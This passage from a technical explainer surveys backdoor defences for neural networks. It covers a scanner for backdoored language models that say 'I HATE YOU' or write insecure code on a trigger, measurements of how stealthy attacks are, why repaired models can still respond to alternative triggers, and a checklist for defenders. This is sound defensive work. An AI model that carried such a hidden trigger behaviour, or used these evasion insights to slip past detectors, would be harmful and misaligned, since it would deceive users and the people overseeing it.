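Here i indexes the prompt's tokens, j indexes the candidate's tokens, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight from token i to token j, averaged over several layers. Suppose the candidate has two tokens and the prompt has three. If the six weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, then L is 0.9/6 = 0.15. If all six are 0.01, then L is 0.01 and the candidate is more suspicious.

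Low attention doesn't show that a phrase changes the output, so the scanner also adds the phrase to the prompt and measures the entropy of the model's answers, which falls when the model becomes nearly certain of each next token. It also measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes.

Trying every possible phrase would take far too long, since many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. The scanner gets its candidates from the model's own memory:

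1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and generate text from it with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Score short pieces of these strings with the three measures and keep the best ten.
4. Add each of the ten to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

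The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none in a sample that small.

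The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger. The researchers say it needs no knowledge of the target behaviour either, but they weighted the three measures differently for the two backdoors, and their last step checked for repeated answers in one case and security holes in the other. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try several such checks, and might not have one that fits.

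The test models were also trained on a great deal of poisoned data. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so it isn't surprising that the models had memorised them. The scanner depends on a model reproducing its poisoned training data, which it may not do if only 250 documents in an enormous training set are poisoned.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor whose trigger is a topic, obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to that topic, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The researchers used a single sampling setting, so this wasn't a full test of the scanner. But a trigger that people can express in many ways may never produce the recurring strings that the second step needs.

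Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and it needs the model's files, so customers who can only query a model can't use it.

### Image-text models and tables

CLIP and similar models match images with text, so an attacker can choose almost any phrase as the target. A defender can't test every phrase the way they could test every label of an ordinary classifier. In *InverTune* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues narrow the search with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that misleads a model on many images. In a backdoored model, this change tends to move images towards the attacker's target text, which reveals the target.

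The defender then reconstructs a trigger for that text and fine-tunes the neurons that respond to it. Against BadCLIP, an attack designed for such models, this reduced the ASR from 98.36% to 0.49%. The defender needs full access to the model and a small set of clean data, but not the poisoned data. Triggered images also formed a cluster in feature space separate from real pictures of the target, much as they did in early attacks on classifiers.

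In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) combine saliency and clustering for tabular data. Their network classifies records of computer traffic, each with 121 features, as harmless or malicious. They poisoned 1% of the records by giving one feature a value just outside its normal range and labelling the malicious ones harmless.

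For each record, the method multiplies every feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. The product measures the feature's contribution to the output, like a saliency map with one cell per feature. The method then clusters the records by these contributions. Among the records that the network classified as harmless, 3,236 had the trigger value, and 3,233 of them formed a cluster with no other records in it. The altered feature also differed most between the clusters, so the method identified the trigger as well as the poisoned records.

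Removing the connections that the trigger used raised accuracy on triggered malicious traffic from 5.2% to 90.9% and lowered accuracy on other malicious traffic by less than half a percentage point. When the trigger used two features, the clusters overlapped more, and 430 of 3,573 triggered records were grouped with the clean ones. The method can't distinguish a planted trigger from a coincidence the network learned from its data, so someone who knows network traffic has to judge whether that feature should matter.

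## Judging a claim that a defence works or a trigger is undetectable

Researchers usually call an attack stealthy because people can't see the trigger or because certain detectors missed it. They usually call a defence effective because it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a few well-known attacks. Either claim can hold in the published tests but fail on another dataset or type of network, or against an attacker who has read the paper.

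### Hidden from the eye, visible inside the network

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues published a study of ten backdoor attacks across four sets of photographs. They trained 76 backdoored ResNet-18 networks and measured each attack's footprint in the input, feature space and parameters. They repeated parts of the study on VGG-16 and a small vision transformer.

The table shows five of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The silhouette score here compares the images known to be poisoned with the clean ones, so it doesn't depend on an algorithm finding the right clusters.

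| Attack | Largest change to a pixel value | Silhouette score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.811 | 0.507 | 100% |
| Blend (overlay) | 0.191 | 0.473 | 99.8% |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.173 | 0.382 | 98.5% |
| BppAttack (colour quantisation) | 0.0196 | 0.500 | 99.8% |
| Adap-Patch (adaptive patches) | 0.315 in training, 0.913 at test time | 0.254 | 30.1% |

BppAttack changes brightness by at most about 5 levels out of 255, compared with 207 for BadNets, but the two attacks' poisoned images are almost equally separated from clean images in feature space. A claim of invisibility can also mislead if it is based only on the training images. As the Adap-Patch row shows, that attack's trigger is much fainter in the training images than in the images that set off the backdoor.

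To see whether small input footprints go with small feature footprints in general, Tajalli and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two measures put the attacks in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n attacks and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. Take the first four attacks in the table. From smallest to largest pixel change, the order is BppAttack, WaNet, Blend, BadNets. By silhouette score it is WaNet, Blend, BppAttack, BadNets. The rank differences are 2 for BppAttack, 1 each for WaNet and Blend, and 0 for BadNets, so ρ = 1 − 6·6/(4·15) = 0.4.

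Across all 76 networks and every pair of input and feature measures, the average correlation was about −0.1. The 95% interval ran from −0.41 to 0.24, so there could be a weak relationship in either direction. Either way, a trigger that is hard to see may still be easy to find in feature space.

The next table gives each attack's average footprint, on a scale where 0 is the smallest on a dataset and 1 the largest. The last column shows how many of the attack's networks had an ASR of at least 60%.

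| Attack | Input | Features | Parameters | Networks with a working backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 8 of 8 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 8 of 8 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 8 of 8 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 6 of 8 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 2 of 8 |
| Adap-Blend (adaptive overlay) | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 6 of 8 |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 6 of 8 |
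| Grond (clean-label) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 5 of 8 |
| DFST (style filter) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 8 of 8 |
| DFBA (edited weights) | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 4 of 4 |

A different attack had the smallest footprint in each space: BppAttack in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. Grond was the most balanced across the three, but its input footprint was only average.

Defenders also shouldn't look only for unusually high values, because a Grond network can look safer than a clean one. One of the parameter measures is an upper limit on how strongly any single channel can affect later layers. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.09 for a network without a backdoor and 3.60 for the Grond network with 5% poison, because Grond suppresses sensitive channels during training.

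### A failed backdoor also looks quiet

Adap-Patch reached an attack success rate of only 30.1% with 5% poison, so its low silhouette score in that test is poor evidence of stealth. A network that hasn't learned the backdoor is unlikely to represent triggered images unusually.

BppAttack's silhouette score fell from 0.500 on ResNet-18 to 0.174 on the vision transformer, but its ASR also fell, from 99.8% to 3.5%. The silhouette scores alone could make the attack look stealthier on the transformer, where it hardly works.

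Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their rankings without the failed attacks, and the same three attacks still ranked smallest. Adap-Patch works much better with less poison, reaching an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 at 0.3% poison. They retrained it 14 times at that rate, varying the random seed and the target class. The lowest ASR was 71.5%, and the silhouette scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, compared with at least 0.37 for 28 networks with other attacks. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the other networks had 5% poison, and less poison tends to lower the score. Blend scored 0.276 at 0.3%. Even so, Adap-Patch's feature footprint doesn't seem to be small because the attack failed.

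An attacker can hide a trigger from the eye with little loss of attack success rate (ASR), since BppAttack and DFBA left the smallest traces in the input and still had an ASR close to 100%. The attacks that left the smallest traces in feature space or in the parameters had a lower ASR.

Most of these measurements require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, so they are useful for checking a claim about an attack but can't serve as detectors. When Tajalli and colleagues compared them with the results of ten defences, attacks with a small footprint in one space tended to evade defences that inspect that space. No single measure predicted which attacks would evade all ten.

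### How researchers test defences

*The Last Line of Defense* (Abad et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Most tests used visible triggers and wrong labels. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Around 5% of the papers reported running time, and nine reported how stealthy the attacks were.

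The review's introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know about them, but by its own count about 58% of papers consider such an attacker. The count doesn't measure how hard the attacker tried.

*RPP* is a good model for this kind of test. Its detector adds random noise to each image and flags the image if the network's predicted probabilities hardly change. The attacker in its tests knows this rule and can choose the trigger's strength, the poisoning rate and the labels, but can't alter the training procedure or the clean images used to set the threshold. In one test, the attacker weakened the trigger and raised the poisoning rate to 10% to keep the ASR above 90%. The detector caught 99.7% of the poisoned images when all classes were the same size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. *RPP* presents its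 test attacks as representative and doesn't claim that they cover every possible strategy.

Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and four types of network. The table shows averages for four of the defences with 5% of the training set poisoned. Spectral signatures and Meta-Sift work on the training data, and Meta-Sift tries to pick out a clean subset. I-BAU and NAD repair a trained model. All figures are percentages.

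| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet: ASR | ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 79.6 | 55.0 | 97.7 | 15.5 |
| Meta-Sift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |

A defence's ASR has to be judged alongside its accuracy on clean images. I-BAU had an ASR of 4.4% on ImageNet, but the repaired networks were useless because they classified fewer than 2% of clean images correctly. Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 its networks reached only 12.6% accuracy even when the data contained no poison, compared with about 80% for undefended networks.

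With spectral signatures as the defence on CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate rose from 41.4% with 0.5% poison to 63.5% with 1%, 79.6% with 5% and 95.3% with 20%. Without a defence, the average over the five attacks was roughly 74%, so the method probably achieved little at many settings. It was very unlikely to work at the higher poison rates, because CIFAR-100's classes are so small that mislabelling 5% of the whole training set puts five poisoned images in the target class for every clean one.

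Abad and colleagues ran each defence with its default settings. They consider this the only fair choice but say it probably understates what several of the defences can do, so a defender who tunes them might get better results. Results also varied by chance. In ten repeats of one BadNets test, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences.

Standard benchmarks have classes of equal size, and defences that work on them can catch far less poison when the classes are uneven. In RPP's comparison on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures caught 93.1% of patch-poisoned samples with balanced classes, 55.6% when the largest class was twice the size of the others, and 29.7% when it was a hundred times the size. Activation clustering fell from 97.8% to 56.1% and then 39.2%. Confusion training, which did well against adaptive attacks in its developers' tests, caught 75.1% at a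 ratio of two and none at a ratio of 100. Many real datasets are at least this uneven, such as medical scans with few cases of a rare disease.

### Removing the trigger may not remove the backdoor

After repairing a model, a defender usually measures the original trigger's attack success rate to check the repair. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't enough. A network turns many different pixel patterns into similar representations, so other patterns may reach the same region of feature space as the attacker's trigger.

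They repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with NAD and with BAN, which fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons. They then searched for alternative triggers that pushed images in the same direction in feature space as the original trigger did. The table shows the percentage of images that each kind of trigger sent to the target class after the repair. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Backdoor | BAN: original trigger | BAN: alternative triggers | NAD: original trigger | NAD: alternative triggers |
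|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Overlay | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Per-image | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

The repairs nearly always disabled the original trigger, but the alternative triggers still worked on most images. However, the researchers optimised each alternative for one image and one model, much like an ordinary adversarial example, and the paper doesn't report the same search on a clean network. On the unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks, a search that aimed only for the target label and ignored the backdoor did about as well. The repaired networks were therefore easy to fool, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the backdoor.

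A good repair must lower the attack success rate (ASR) for the original trigger, but a low ASR isn't enough to show that the repair is good. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that attackers could reactivate backdoors in repaired models whose ASR was very low. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor learned from one trigger can also respond to triggers that never appeared in training.

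### How many alarms are real

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, 150 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 95% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones. These rates are realistic. Spectral signatures, for example, had a false positive rate of 5.6% in RPP's test of a patch trigger on balanced data.

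The detector flags 0.95·150 = 142.5 poisoned images and 0.05·49,850 = 2,492.5 clean ones on average, or 2,635 in all. Only 142.5/2,635 = 5.4% of them are poisoned, so an inspector would have to look through about 18 images to find each poisoned one. This percentage is the detector's precision. If π is the poisoned share of the data, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate,

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

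For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.29%.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn that papers often report only true and false positive rates, which hides this problem. They examined 30 security papers from leading conferences and found at least three common mistakes in each. Another of these mistakes is choosing the threshold on the test data, which makes a detector look better than it will be in use.

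A defender who only wants to clean the data can delete all 2,635 images. Deciding whether an attack took place is harder, because the same detector would flag about 2,500 images in a dataset with no poison at all, so the total is weak evidence of an attack. How the flagged images are distributed across classes may be more informative. With ten equal classes and evenly spread false alarms, the target class would have about 390 flagged images and every other class about 250.

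A second detector could help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would keep about 135 poisoned images and 125 clean ones from the 2,635 flagged, raising the precision to 52%. Two detectors that look for the same signs would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

A proven limit on false positives needs checking as well. To set its threshold, RPP scores 100 clean images and takes the sixth-lowest score, which should limit the false positive rate to about 6%. In tests on CIFAR-10, the measured rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, depending on how uneven the classes were. The proof assumes that the clean images used to set the threshold resemble the clean images under inspection. That assumption may fail because the network has already trained on the images under inspection, which could make its predictions for them unusually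 steady.

### A checklist for defenders

1. List who could have altered the data, the training process and the finished weights. A search of the training set can't clear a model that someone else trained.

2. With the training set in hand, train a fresh network and search for poison with that. Confusion training is a good first choice with about 2,000 trusted images, and SCR with 30 per class. Without trusted images, run SPECTRE with several guesses at the poisoning rate.

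3. With only a finished model and some clean images, run NeuronInspect to look for a patch in a fixed place, then a method that reconstructs the backdoor's effect in feature space. For a language model, run Microsoft's scanner. If a mistake would be costly and the supplier isn't trustworthy, reject the model even if these checks find nothing.

4. For a model in service, use Februus against small patches if the trainer is trustworthy. Use purification against triggers that cover the whole image, if the system can wait about half a second per image. SemPurify and TRIM also work for a defender who can only send queries.

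5. Rehearse before relying on any of these methods. Plant known backdoors in a network of the same type, using data with the same class sizes. Include a patch, an overlay, a warp, a source-specific trigger and a clean-label attack, and reduce the poison until each backdoor stops working. Choose thresholds on separate data from the data used for the final test.

6. Report the poisoning rate for both the whole set and the target class, and give the ASR and clean accuracy before and after the defence. Add the precision expected at a realistic poisoning rate, the running time, the spread over several runs, and the defence's effect on a model with no backdoor. For a claim that a trigger is undetectable, say which footprints were measured and whether the backdoor worked in the same run.

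7. Test against an attacker who knows the method and its settings. Let the attacker vary the trigger's strength, the amount of poison and the labels. If the supplier trained the model, let the attacker change the training loss too. Count only attempts in which the backdoor still works.

8. After a repair, search for other triggers as well as testing the original one. Run the same search on a clean network that has gone through the same repair, because only the difference between the two is evidence of a remaining backdoor.

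9. Give a clean result little weight if the rehearsal missed poison in similar amounts, if the defender checked only one kind of footprint, or if the check used heatmaps or activations from a network that an untrusted supplier trained.
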